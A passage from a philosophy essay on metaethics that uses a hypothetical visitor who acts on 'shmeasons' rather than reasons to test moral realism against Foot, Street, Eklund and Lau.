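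This gives the realist some encouragement, but the two cases may differ in their practical consequences. People who relied on pigs to fly would presumably fail at whatever they were trying to do with the pigs, while the visitor can rely on shmeasons for the rest of its life and still finish an excellent chart.

### When the visitor agrees with us

The visitor that uses the concept of shmeasons in place of reasons can agree with everything we say about reasons and still not help. It can accept that agony gives everyone who can relieve it a reason to do so, that this is true whatever anyone thinks or wants, and that it is true of the visitor itself. The visitor is then bound, by the definition we have used throughout, but it acts on shmeasons instead. The egoist and Street's constructivist, by contrast, reject universal reasons by denying something we say. The egoist denies that another person's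 pain is a reason for him, and the constructivist denies that the man's pain is a reason for Caligula to help.

The visitor can treat reasons themselves as Foot's guest treats the rule about invitations. It can agree that they apply to it and ask what that has to do with its decisions. We can't answer that question by giving it another reason, so the natural reply to Foot's comparison of morality with etiquette, which was to prove that morality gives everyone reasons, would not answer the visitor.

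We also can't accuse the visitor of the faults we found in other outsiders. It notices the man's pain and doesn't contradict itself. Its own judgments also motivate it, unlike the professor's, so when it sees that it has a shmeason to cross the road, it crosses. If motivational internalism is true of "ought", a parallel claim may be true of "ought*", and the visitor meets that condition.

Eklund is inclined to think that there is no further question about which concept to use, even if it can feel as though there must be one. A mere realist can be untroubled by this and still say that the visitor does wrong, that it has a strong reason to stop, and that we have every reason to make it stop if we can. All of this would be true, and she has no reason to exchange her concepts for the visitor's, since only shmeasons favour the exchange. But she cannot also say that the visitor is mistaken about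 anything.

An ardent realist wants to add that the visitor is mistaken. Lau (2022) doubts that there is any standpoint free of evaluative concepts from which we could persuade everyone to adopt ours. That alone would not defeat the ardent realist, because the visitor might be mistaken even if no one could convince it, just as a stubborn man can be wrong about the shape of the Earth. But we can say what the man is wrong about. It is harder to say what the visitor is wrong about, because it has already agreed that the pain is awful and that it is a reason to help.
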